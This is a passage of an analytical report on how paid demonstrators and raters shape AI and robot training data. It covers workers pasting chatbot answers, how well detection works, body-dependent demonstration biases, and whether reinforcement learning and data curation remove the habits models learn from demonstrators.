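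The survey of InstructGPT's workers gives this theory little support. Of the 18 people who stated their nationality, one was Zimbabwean and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. But that count leaves out more than half of the team, and OpenAI may have hired other people for ChatGPT.

The workers' own writing also seems too brief to explain much. Ouyang and colleagues report that the example answers averaged 38 tokens for questions workers wrote and 88 for questions from customers. In total, the answers contain about 620,000 tokens, or roughly 470,000 words. If the workers used "delve" once in every 20,000 words, it would appear only about 23 times. Fine-tuning can amplify a style from few examples, so this does not rule out the theory, but short answers leave little room for the kind of phrase in which chatbots use the word.

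Ratings could also explain why models use "delve" so often, even if no worker ever wrote the word. A language model can already produce it after training on internet text. If raters from any country slightly prefer answers that sound formal or thorough, training on their ratings will make the model use such words more often.

If demonstrators are the source of the overused word, it should be unusually common in their answers, and the model should start to overuse it after supervised fine-tuning. If raters are the source, the increase should come later, during training on their preferences. Researchers could also ask raters from Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States to choose between two versions of a paragraph that differ only in that word. Comparing their choices would show whether the variety of English matters or whether most people reward the same formal style.

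The origin of a writer's English is hard to infer from the language of a data set. Of the 130 people who contributed to the English part of Aya, 95 spoke English as a second language.

### When expertise matters

Expertise differs from opinion because an expert can be right where other workers are wrong. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Training on these preferences rewards a model for inventing addresses. Paying someone to click on the links would help in a way that hiring people with different opinions would not.

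That example requires care more than knowledge, and laypeople can also do some tasks that appear to need experts. Beck cites a study in which experts and laypeople agreed about equally well when sorting job descriptions into official categories. Other researchers let laypeople help identify fish species by asking them which pictures looked alike instead of asking for the species' name. Redesigning a task can sometimes cost a company less than hiring biologists.

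Because experts are scarce and expensive, companies tend to rely on a few of them and assume that their answers are correct. If one cardiologist writes most of a model's examples about heart disease, the model may learn that doctor's preferred treatments along with general medical knowledge. Snow and colleagues suspected that the individual experts in their study had similar biases.

For robots, the equivalent of expertise is skill with the controls, which made a large difference in Mandlekar and colleagues' tests. People who know the task well don't necessarily have this skill. An excellent cook may steer a robot arm clumsily, and the recording will show the clumsy steering.

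### Bodies and homes

Some companies hire demonstrators partly for their bodies. In 2024, Tesla advertised for people to gather data for its humanoid robot, Optimus, while wearing motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets. *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall (170 to 180 centimetres) and able to walk for more than seven hours a day. Pay started at $25.25 an hour. In the advertisement, Tesla linked the height limits to the suits, but the limits also exclude most women and many men from the data.

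The effect of a demonstrator's height depends on how developers translate human movements into robot movements. Suppose two people put a box on a shelf 150 centimetres from the floor, each with a straight arm 60 centimetres long. One has shoulders at 145 centimetres and raises the arm about 5 degrees above the horizontal. The other has shoulders at 125 centimetres and raises it about 25 degrees. A robot that copies the average of their joint angles will raise its arm about 15 degrees. If its shoulders are at 145 centimetres and its arm is also 60 centimetres long, its hand will end up about 10 centimetres too high.

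If developers record the position of the hand instead, both people's hands finish at 150 centimetres, and the robot can calculate the angles it needs. This removes most of the effect of height on the recordings, although a short person may still approach the shelf differently or stand closer to it. Developers can also make the recordings consistent by recruiting people of similar height, as long as the robot has similar proportions.

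Equipment that fits badly could cause a related error. If a sensor glove is too large, its sensors may sit beyond the wearer's finger joints and record the fingers as straighter than they are. This error would be systematic because it would affect everyone with small hands. A vendor could buy gloves in several sizes or hire only people whose hands fit the one it has. The second choice is cheaper, but the people the vendor rejects may grip small or wide objects in ways that would then be missing from the robot's training data.

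The closest evidence on mismatched equipment concerns robots rather than people. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of recordings. In the configurations the team tested, training data from robots with different calibrations remained usable as long as some of it matched the calibration of the robot that would run the policy. When that robot was out of calibration, all 30 attempts failed. By analogy, mixing well-fitting and badly fitting gloves might do little harm if enough recordings were accurate. But a glove's error may differ from person to person, and nobody wears the glove when the trained robot works.

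Hiring also determines which homes and objects appear in the data. Longyu Big Data, a Chinese company, requires its data collectors to be between 18 and 40 and to have finished high school. It employs about 100 collectors, nearly 60 percent of whom are stay-at-home mothers working part time, according to *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026). Those who work from home earn 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month ($442 to $590).

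One of them, a mother of two, uses a gripper to pick up things around her home while her children sleep. On one day in May 2026, she picked up building blocks and toy cars, among other things. The size and strength of her fingers matter less with a gripper than they would if a camera filmed her bare hands. The toys may matter more, because training data from homes like hers would include plenty of blocks on the floor but perhaps few walking frames or pill organizers. The age limit excludes demonstrators over 40, so it also excludes many of their homes.

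Clients can correct some of this through what they order. Wang Yanan, who collects data for another Chinese company, Shanxi Boyue Technology, said clients often want the same task done in several settings, such as folding clothes on a bed, beside a sofa and next to a washing machine. Khazatsky and colleagues also varied the settings in *DROID*. Collectors moved the robot to a new scene about every 20 minutes, and software chose the next task at random so that collectors would not favor easy tasks or nearby objects. A company could therefore keep its current workers and send them to older people's homes.

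No study appears to have trained separate policies on demonstrators of different heights, ages or hand sizes and compared them. These differences could plausibly affect what a robot learns, through joint angles and badly fitting gloves, but the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, a developer that already stores a code for each operator could also record height, arm length and hand length. It could then train one policy on demonstrations from people of similar build and another on the same number from an equally skilled group of mixed build, and test both on high shelves, low cupboards and small objects.

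## When paid demonstrators use AI to do the work

If a company hires a cardiologist to write about heart disease and the cardiologist pastes in a chatbot's answer, the model trained on it learns to imitate the chatbot rather than the cardiologist.

### Why pasting pays

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract. The researchers expected the task to take about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who pasted in a chatbot's summary and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

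Hourly pay removes this gain, but pasting a chatbot's answer still saves effort. Short time limits are another reason to do it, since a rater with 15 minutes to check 500 words on an unfamiliar subject may not be able to finish alone, while a chatbot gives a verdict in seconds. Santy and colleagues expect such shortcuts where pay has replaced people's own interest in the task.

An audit that rewards fluency can increase the chatbot's share of the data. If 30 of 100 submitted answers come from a chatbot, and reviewers accept 95 percent of these but only 80 percent of the answers people wrote, the chatbot supplies 34 percent of the training set. The reviewers may have good reasons for their preference. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the follow-up to the 2023 study, summaries that seemed to come from a chatbot kept 40.1 percent of the abstract's important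 keywords, compared with 31.2 percent for the others.

### Substitution, polishing and permitted tools

A worker can have a chatbot supply both the content and the wording, or decide what to say and have the chatbot rewrite it. In the second case, the data keep the worker's judgment but lose some of the worker's style. Stanford's business school described a survey of online study participants in which about two thirds said they had never used AI for open-ended questions. Among those who had, the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

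*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even light editing by a language model changed a text's meaning.

When the employer allows a tool, the buyer knows what it is getting. Velutharambath and colleagues used a language model in their own research. Two of them sorted free-text survey replies into 26 themes, and the model did the same job separately. The researchers examined the model's list, found many near-duplicates, and adopted two themes they had missed. Robot operators also use a permitted tool when they call up a ready-made routine to turn the robot's wrist.

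### The 2023 study of crowd workers

Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers, each condensing an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to about 100 words.

Off-the-shelf detectors did not work well enough. GPTZero, for example, recognized only six of ten summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. So they trained their own detector on the original abstracts, 128 human summaries from an earlier study, and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99 percent of the examples they had held back from training.

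The detector gave each new summary a probability of being machine-written. The researchers attributed 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) to a chatbot when they counted every score above 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) when they counted only scores above 98 percent. The often-quoted range of "33 to 46 percent" reflects only this choice of cutoff. Because there were so few summaries, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 20 to 45 percent for the strict cutoff and from 31 to 61 percent for the looser one.

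Records of workers' keystrokes support the estimate. The detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Under the strict cutoff, it flagged ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract. However, the 99 percent accuracy applies to unedited ChatGPT text produced with the task's own instructions. The detector might have missed workers who used another model or rewrote the output.

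### What requests and barriers achieved

The follow-up first gave the task to 161 workers on Prolific four to six weeks later. Depending on the counting method, 33 to 35 percent of the summaries seemed to come from a chatbot.

The researchers then randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some workers saw a direct request not to use chatbots, some saw an indirect one ("in your own words"), and some saw neither. Within each of these three conditions, some had to work from an image of the abstract, some could not copy or paste, and some faced no barrier. The direct request combined with the image reduced estimated chatbot use from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. The indirect request had no significant effect on the detector's estimate.

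The direct request also lowered the share of keywords that summaries kept by 5.8 percent. The researchers suggest that workers became wary of reusing the abstract's wording, even though doing so is a legitimate way to summarize. Disabling paste also means a company can no longer use pasting as evidence of AI use.

Asking workers afterward is no substitute. Of 31 people whose behavior pointed strongly to a chatbot, only 11 admitted using one.

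### Measurements on current platforms

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what they copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if a respondent copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI. Pasting was impossible for the group in the last row of the table, so they estimated that share by inspecting each response.

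| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The first three rows differ by at most four people, so they are weak evidence about the effect of requests or survey length. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. Pay cannot explain it, because both groups got $1.25 for the same five-minute survey. In both groups, earlier clients had also approved more than 98 percent of each participant's work. The gap looks like a selection effect. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together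 or been the same person.

Disabling paste on Mechanical Turk did not produce careful human answers. Among participants who could not paste, 29 percent of responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question. Another 14 percent had no keystroke data, probably because those participants had switched off the script that recorded it.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate in a larger sample of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. The researchers looked for pasted text and for answers with too few keystrokes for their length, then checked each case by hand. About 9 percent of participants had submitted answers that they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a company that paid for good results would have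 rewarded them.

Chatbot use on Prolific may not have fallen since 2023. The newer studies used surveys, and giving an opinion takes less work than summarizing a medical paper. They also looked for pasting instead of analyzing style.

### Expert contractors

There are reports of people doing expert work being dismissed for using AI, but no measured rate. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three people who worked on projects for OpenAI, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One said that "tons" of people had been caught. Another, who lost the job for using AI, said, "I felt no joy in the work." Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit AI use and that it removes people as soon as it confirms a case.

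Dismissals show that the practice exists and that reviewers catch some of it. Neither the dismissals nor interviews with three contractors are enough to estimate how many people do it without being caught.

Instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use automatic detectors, because these are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. The instructions also ask reviewers to judge the overall pattern of signs, such as repetitive wording, many dashes and very fast work, and not to tell workers what gave them away. Mercor's contractors also work under time-tracking software meant to stop them from using AI, according to Outsource Accelerator.

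Speed is weak evidence that someone used AI. In the follow-up to the 2023 study, people who admitted using a chatbot took 21.9 percent less time, which would raise effective pay from $15 an hour to about $19. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

Keystrokes are better evidence that someone wrote their own answer in a short survey than in expert work, because retyping a chatbot's survey answer takes about as long as writing one. Someone like Katya, whose tasks took hours, could retype a page of chatbot output in 20 minutes and leave a record full of keystrokes.

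### How far to trust a detector

The value of a detector depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of chatbot answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If 9 percent of all answers come from a chatbot, 36 percent of the flagged answers were written by humans. If 84 percent come from a chatbot, as on Mechanical Turk, that share falls to about 1 percent. The same detector could therefore justify discarding answers on one platform but be a poor basis for dismissing workers on another.

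Simple questions can help identify participants who use chatbots. Xu and Malkin asked participants for the shape of a red ball. Most suspected chatbot users called it a sphere or spherical, while most others called it round or a circle. Suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read (67 percent correct, compared with 91 percent). The researchers suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. A question with a known answer could therefore help catch them even when their writing looks excellent.

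Some newer tools look for programs that complete entire surveys on their own. Prolific's own checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Prolific funded the study and has a commercial interest in the result. The test did not cover the more common problem of a person pasting in a paragraph written by AI.

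### What the model learns

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate pasted chatbot answers just as it does any others. Xu and Malkin also asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the 153 others. At those rates, a model that learned from a dataset with 30 percent chatbot answers would name a scientist or technologist about 11 percent of the time, although hardly any human did.

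Answers become less varied when demonstrators use AI, which is hard to notice when reading them one at a time. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle data, a typical chatbot answer mentioned four themes and a typical human answer mentioned one, so a reviewer might prefer the chatbot's fuller answer. But the chatbot answers were much more similar to one another, scoring 0.535 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.347 for the human answers.

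A chatbot's factual mistakes enter the data too. Ilia Shumailov, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Outsource Accelerator, warned that models trained on a chatbot's text learn its errors, and that the origin of those errors then becomes harder to trace. Labeling the text "human data" makes tracing harder still, because the developer has no reason to look for a chatbot's mistakes in it.

Raters can also pass on a chatbot's preferences. If at least three of five raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better and follow its advice, their votes decide the majority. When each rater independently has a 40 percent chance of doing this, it happens on about 32 percent of items. The raters will appear to agree unusually well, and because they only click on an answer, reviewers have no writing to check for signs of AI use.

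### When developers choose model-written data

Lambert's RLHF Book reports that developers often train on model-written answers deliberately and with good results, so they might not mind receiving some from contractors. An answer pasted from a strong chatbot may well be better than a careless human one, judging by the keyword counts.

Much of the benefit, however, comes from choosing and filtering the answers. Consider the extreme case in which workers paste in answers from the very model the developer is training. The average training step is then

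E[∇ log π(a | o)] = 0

where the answers a come from the model π itself, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make an answer more likely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely, and over the model's own answers these changes cancel out. The developer has paid for human writing and, on average, taught the model nothing.

A model can learn from training data it wrote entirely itself if a filter removes most of the errors. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of programming problems, and the developer keeps every correct program and only 5 percent of the wrong ones. About 97 percent of the programs in the training set are then correct. If a reviewer instead judges fluency and accepts 95 percent of correct and incorrect programs alike, the share of correct programs stays at 60 percent.

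A developer that chooses the source of its AI-written answers can also use a model stronger than the one it is training, vary the instructions and remove answers that are too similar. Workers tend to use whatever chatbot they have, and Veselovsky and colleagues found from keystroke records that workers often copied the task's instructions. If hundreds of people give the same instructions to the same chatbot, the answers will be very similar.

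A developer can limit the share of synthetic answers, drop them if they cause trouble and keep them out of its tests only if it knows which answers are synthetic. A test set that contains undisclosed ones will favor models that imitate the same chatbot. The developer may also face legal trouble, because OpenAI's rules forbid using its models' output to train competing products, as The Decoder pointed out in connection with the 2023 study.

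Some researchers who find AI-written answers in their data keep them anyway. Of the 100 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. More than half of the 44 excluded those answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Some of the other 56 may have received AI-written answers without noticing.

The harm from undisclosed chatbot text depends on what the developer was paying for. A developer that needed accurate summaries may lose little beyond the money it could have saved by running the chatbot itself. It loses much more if it wanted people's opinions, their natural variety, or expert answers to questions that models get wrong.

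### Faking a physical demonstration

A chatbot cannot do physical tasks such as slicing a mango, and a convincing fake of a robot demonstration needs more than realistic images. In teleoperation, the recorded joint positions must match the camera footage, and the object must move when the gripper touches it. Video of chores is easier to fake because it contains fewer measurements.

The incentive to fake a demonstration depends on whether the person would do the work anyway. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a garment worker in China who earns an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour for wearing a head camera while she sews. She has to sew anyway, so she gains nothing by faking it. People who film for Mifeng, a data company backed by AGIBOT, start at 20 yuan per valid hour and may pay up to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. At the maximum rent, their first two hours barely cover the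 rental, which gives them a reason to produce more footage than their chores provide.

Paid demonstrators could film the same chore again under a new name, crop or mirror an old clip and resubmit it, or wipe a table that is already clean. They could also generate a video with AI. Software could check the video against readings from the phone's motion sensors, which should match every shake of the picture, but only if the company collects them.

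A robot operator could secretly let an existing policy steer the arm, or replay an earlier recording with the objects in the same places. Each recording would show a real robot completing the task, so a reviewer watching them one at a time would see nothing wrong. Comparing recordings could reveal the replay, because people never repeat a movement exactly.

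## Whether later training removes demonstrators' habits

Working conditions may well matter less every year, because demonstrations are now only a starting point for many models. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. They also have other models rate answers, and use software to discard demonstrations that do harm. After a robot has practiced making espresso hundreds of times, it may no longer matter how a tired operator made it in the first recordings.

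Later training can remove a demonstrator's habit only if it penalizes the habit and the model at least occasionally tries something better. Whoever judges the results must also notice the habit, which is less likely if they work under the same pressures as the demonstrators.

### What a reward changes

Suppose the starting model gives answer a the probability π₀(a), and the answer earns a reward of r(a). (For a robot, a is a movement.) Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for leaving the starting model looks for new probabilities π that maximize

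Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. A larger β increases the penalty for that movement.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so a little extra probability must be worth the same for every answer:

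r(a) − β log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − β = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for answer a by the one for answer b removes Z:

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds don't change. Suppose 30 percent of demonstrators put a folded sock down with the toe pointing left, and the reward depends only on whether the sock is folded. The trained robot will still point the toe left 30 percent of the time.

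Later training makes a penalized habit less common. If 30 percent of a robot's grasps are fumbles, the reward for a fumble is 1 lower than for a clean grasp, and β is 0.5, the odds of a fumble fall from 0.43 to 0.43 × exp(−2), or about 0.058, which is a probability of about 5.5 percent. With β = 2, the robot would still fumble 21 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it would almost never fumble.

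A reward can also shift a habit that it doesn't measure, if the habit affects success. Suppose half the demonstrators grasp slowly and succeed 90 percent of the time, and the other half grasp fast and succeed 70 percent. Training with a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.5 raises the share of slow grasps from 50 to 60 percent.

Behavior that was rare in the demonstrations is harder for later training to bring out. If the starting model recovers from a slip in one in 1,000 cases, and the reward for recovering is 1 higher than for giving up, training with β = 0.5 raises the rate only to about 0.7 percent. A behavior that starts at zero stays there, so an audit that deletes every recovery from the demonstrations can limit what later training achieves.

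### Where practice departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. In practice, a model learns only from what it happens to try. A movement with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 55 percent chance of never occurring in 600 attempts, and if it never occurs, no reward can reinforce it. A neural network's weights also affect many behaviors at once, so training can change a habit even when that habit has no effect on the reward.

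Developers use other penalties too. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, keep a large robot model frozen and train a small network to adjust its movements. They penalize the squared distance between the adjusted movement, a, and the one the large model proposed, ã. If Q(a) is the estimated value of a movement, the best adjustment satisfies

a − ã = ∇Q(a) / 2β

where ∇Q(a) is the direction in which the value rises fastest. If some aspect of the movement makes no difference to the value, the adjustment in that direction is zero and the robot keeps doing what it learned from people. The conclusion is the same as with the usual penalty.

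Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, start from the exponential formula but replace it with something easier to train. They estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that situation. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". They train the policy on all the actions with their labels attached, then run it with the label set to "positive".

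In the simplest version, this follows the same formula as an audit, with the chance of a positive label replacing the chance of acceptance. If 80 percent of clean grasps and 20 percent of fumbles are labeled positive, a robot that starts with 30 percent fumbles ends up with about 10 percent. If two ways of grasping always clear the threshold, the robot keeps using them in the same proportion to each other, even if one is better.

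Repeated rounds of training can reduce fumbles further. If each round starts from the previous round's model and applies the same penalty, two rounds with β = 0.5 reduce fumbles from 30 percent to about 0.8 percent, but the sock's toe still points left as often as before.

### Robots that improve through practice

The best evidence that practice can overcome the limits of demonstrations comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin and colleagues first trained a general robot model, π∗0.6, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each test task. The robot then practiced folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It lost one point for every time step before success and a large number of points for failure, so the reward penalized slowness as well as mistakes.

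Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and a varied set of laundry. The T-shirt and shorts task is a cleaner test because the robot practiced it without human corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, it completed about 50 percent more items per hour. Box assembly needed more data. Each of its two rounds included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second.

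In an experiment by Amin and colleagues, a robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt lay in a certain position. The ordinary success criterion required a folded item on the stack within 200 seconds, regardless of which way the collar faced. The researchers introduced a stricter criterion that counted only shirts with the collar centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. The researchers do not trace the fault to demonstrators, but the experiment suggests that practice can remove such a habit quickly once somebody notices it and counts it as a failure.

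Xu and colleagues studied movements that require great precision, such as driving a small screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable. They began with one to ten hours of demonstrations per task and added 15 minutes to five hours of practice. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 percent, and the hardest phase of some tasks became about three times as fast.

The ceiling on cloned policies doesn't apply to a robot that practices. With the Ethernet cable, half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every expert operator's demonstration. Before practice, the robot often approached the port, drew back, adjusted and tried again. Afterward it usually pushed the connector in with one smooth movement. If that failed, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the connector, which no demonstrator had done.

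Some of the behavior that practice removed may not have come from the demonstrators' habits. A cloned policy can hesitate near a port because its own small errors have put it in an unfamiliar position. Xu and colleagues compare the speeds of the demonstrations and the policies, but don't report how often the operators drew back and tried again.

When the researchers fine-tuned the robot on people's corrections alone, it succeeded with the cable about as often as with their own method but worked much more slowly, because the corrections were only as fast as the people making them. A method that kept the robot very close to its original behavior also succeeded often but improved speed less. Yet removing the penalty for leaving the original behavior hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tested. Practice on a real robot is too slow to search every possible movement, so it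 relies on starting with reasonably good demonstrations.

The practice also covered only a small part of each task. Xu and colleagues chose to improve phases that typically last 5 to 20 seconds, while the full tasks take 30 to 120. The original model still does the rest, including picking up the tools, with whatever pace and style it learned from people. This is a sensible use of robot time, but it makes habits in the easy parts of a job, where nothing goes badly wrong, the least likely to be corrected.

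### Labeling poor demonstrations instead of deleting them

Practicing every chore separately would take a lot of robot time. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to share the benefits of practice across chores. Its general model learns from good and bad demonstrations, failures, and the recordings π∗0.6 made while practicing. Each recording has a tag for its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the stretches with mistakes. At run time, the researchers request a score of 5, no mistakes, and a speed matching the fastest 15 percent of recordings.

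This single model matched the specialists that had practiced espresso, laundry and boxes, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. Versions trained without the tags, or without the recordings robots had made on their own, did worse on all these tasks.

Ai and colleagues tested the tags more directly with demonstrations of laundry folding. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the top 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent. Adding worse recordings could make the model worse without tags, but with tags it kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell.

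Hurried recordings can therefore still be useful to a company with a mixed workforce. However, the tags can separate only the differences they describe. If everyone who earns a 5 also folds sleeves in an awkward order, requesting a 5 will produce that order. The poor behavior also stays in the model, which can reproduce it when asked for a lower score.

Two other results suggest that even habits shared by all the demonstrators can change. In the training data for clearing tables, trash always went in the trash bin and dishes in a separate one. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much better than earlier models. And when it folded shirts on a larger robot for which there was no laundry data, it grasped the cloth from directly above, although operators of the smaller robot had often tilted the gripper. Neither change required a reward, but someone had to give the contrary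 instruction or change the robot's body, and people won't do either to correct a habit they haven't noticed.

### Software that chooses demonstrations

A developer can also remove harmful demonstrations before training. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) rank demonstrations by their effect on a robot's success. They first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, typically 25 times on a real robot, scoring each success as +1 and each failure as −1. They then estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions the robot took. A demonstration ranks higher if it encouraged the actions in successful attempts and lower if it encouraged those in failed attempts.

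In the most revealing test, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in two thirds of the recordings and lifted and repositioned it first in the other third. The policy copied only the sliding. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, sliding became unreliable and the robot failed every time. With training data chosen by CUPID, the robot succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts.

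Two methods that considered how consistent the demonstrations were didn't help, because sliding was the more consistent technique. An auditor would have had no reason to reject it either, since every recording showed a success. The habit became a fault only when conditions changed, and CUPID found it only because the researchers tested the robot under those conditions. The fix also depended on the minority of demonstrators who had lifted the bin. If a pay scheme had led everyone to slide it because that was quicker, selecting among the recordings could not have taught the robot to lift it.

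In another test, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it one way if another book lay on top and a different way if not. The background color in the recordings happened to correlate with the method used, and the robot relied partly on the color to choose between them. Selecting recordings with CUPID raised its success rate from 44 to 84 percent. A similar coincidence could arise if one vendor's workers used one technique in one kind of room.

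Agia and colleagues used demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues had collected from six operators of different skill. They chose recordings by their effect on the robot's success, and the resulting policies were as good as or better than those from a rival method that kept more of the skilled operators' recordings. Human ideas of quality are therefore an imperfect guide to what a robot needs. About 15 percent of the recordings were enough for lifting a cube, but removing almost any of them made the policy worse at fitting a nut over a rod.

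Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, avoid running the robot at all. They score a demonstration by its contribution to

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where S is the situation, A is the action and H is entropy. H(A) is high when the data contain many different actions, and H(A | S) is low when the situation makes the action easy to predict. Suppose there are two situations and two possible actions. Someone who always moves left in one situation and right in the other scores 1 bit. Someone who flips a coin each time scores 0, and so does someone who always moves left.

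Filtering by this score improved policies trained on Mandlekar and colleagues' data by 5 to 10 percent. It helped even on the nut task, where Agia and colleagues found almost nothing worth removing. The two groups trained different kinds of policy, which may explain the disagreement. On a real robot that put a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the best-scoring half, though the best-scoring half worked much better than a random half.

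This kind of score is best at detecting individual workers who behave erratically. A habit that all the workers share is predictable, so it can score well. If everyone grasps 5 millimetres too far to the left, H(A | S) is as low as if everyone grasped in the right place. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that a recording with long pauses can also score well, because a robot that stands still is very easy to predict, and they recommend removing the pauses before scoring. Their method also assumes that every demonstration succeeded, which somebody has to check.

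Demonstrations still need to be selected even when a model has had extensive earlier training. When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0, an earlier general model from Physical Intelligence, it did not learn to ignore the unreliable sliding or the clumsier demonstrations of a knot-tying task. It performed better when trained on the data CUPID had chosen. The order of training can also help. Mirchandani and colleagues' robots learned first from café visitors and then from experts, but with this order the final stage depends on the experts' habits.

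### What language models keep from fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked one kind of habit in language models, the stances they take on issues, through both stages of training. At intervals during training, the researchers had each model write five answers to each of 550 questions from the PRISM conversations, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

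Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning one small model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written examples, barely raised the probability of a neutral stance but raised that of a supportive stance by 0.15.

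Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote the dataset's answers, tended to avoid taking sides. These demonstrators were chatbots rather than paid people, so the experiment did not directly test the effects of wages or deadlines. But it does show a model picking up a trait from the writer of its examples, and a model would presumably pick up a paid writer's caution in the same way.

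The researchers then used three methods to train models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences between answers. PPO trains against a reward model, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO (direct preference optimization), which Ali and colleagues used, also compares the new model with the starting one, but SimPO does not. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive stance.

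| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal and conclude that preference training rarely alters the values set by fine-tuning. "Minimal" is a fair description of DPO's effect on support for climate action, but SimPO's change of 0.27 on the same topic is hard to call minimal. SimPO also moved support the most on all three topics. This is expected because nothing in SimPO keeps the model near its starting point, although the methods also differ in other ways.

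The researchers' explanation for the small changes fits the formula. In ordinary preference data, the chosen and rejected answers usually take much the same stance, so training doesn't reward one stance over another, and the model's odds of taking each stance stay about the same. When the researchers built artificial data in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could change the model's stances considerably.

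Replacing human raters with a model does not by itself remove habits learned in fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so the training in the table already relied on AI feedback. For training to remove a habit, the rating model would have to be instructed to check for it or happen to give lower scores to answers that show it.

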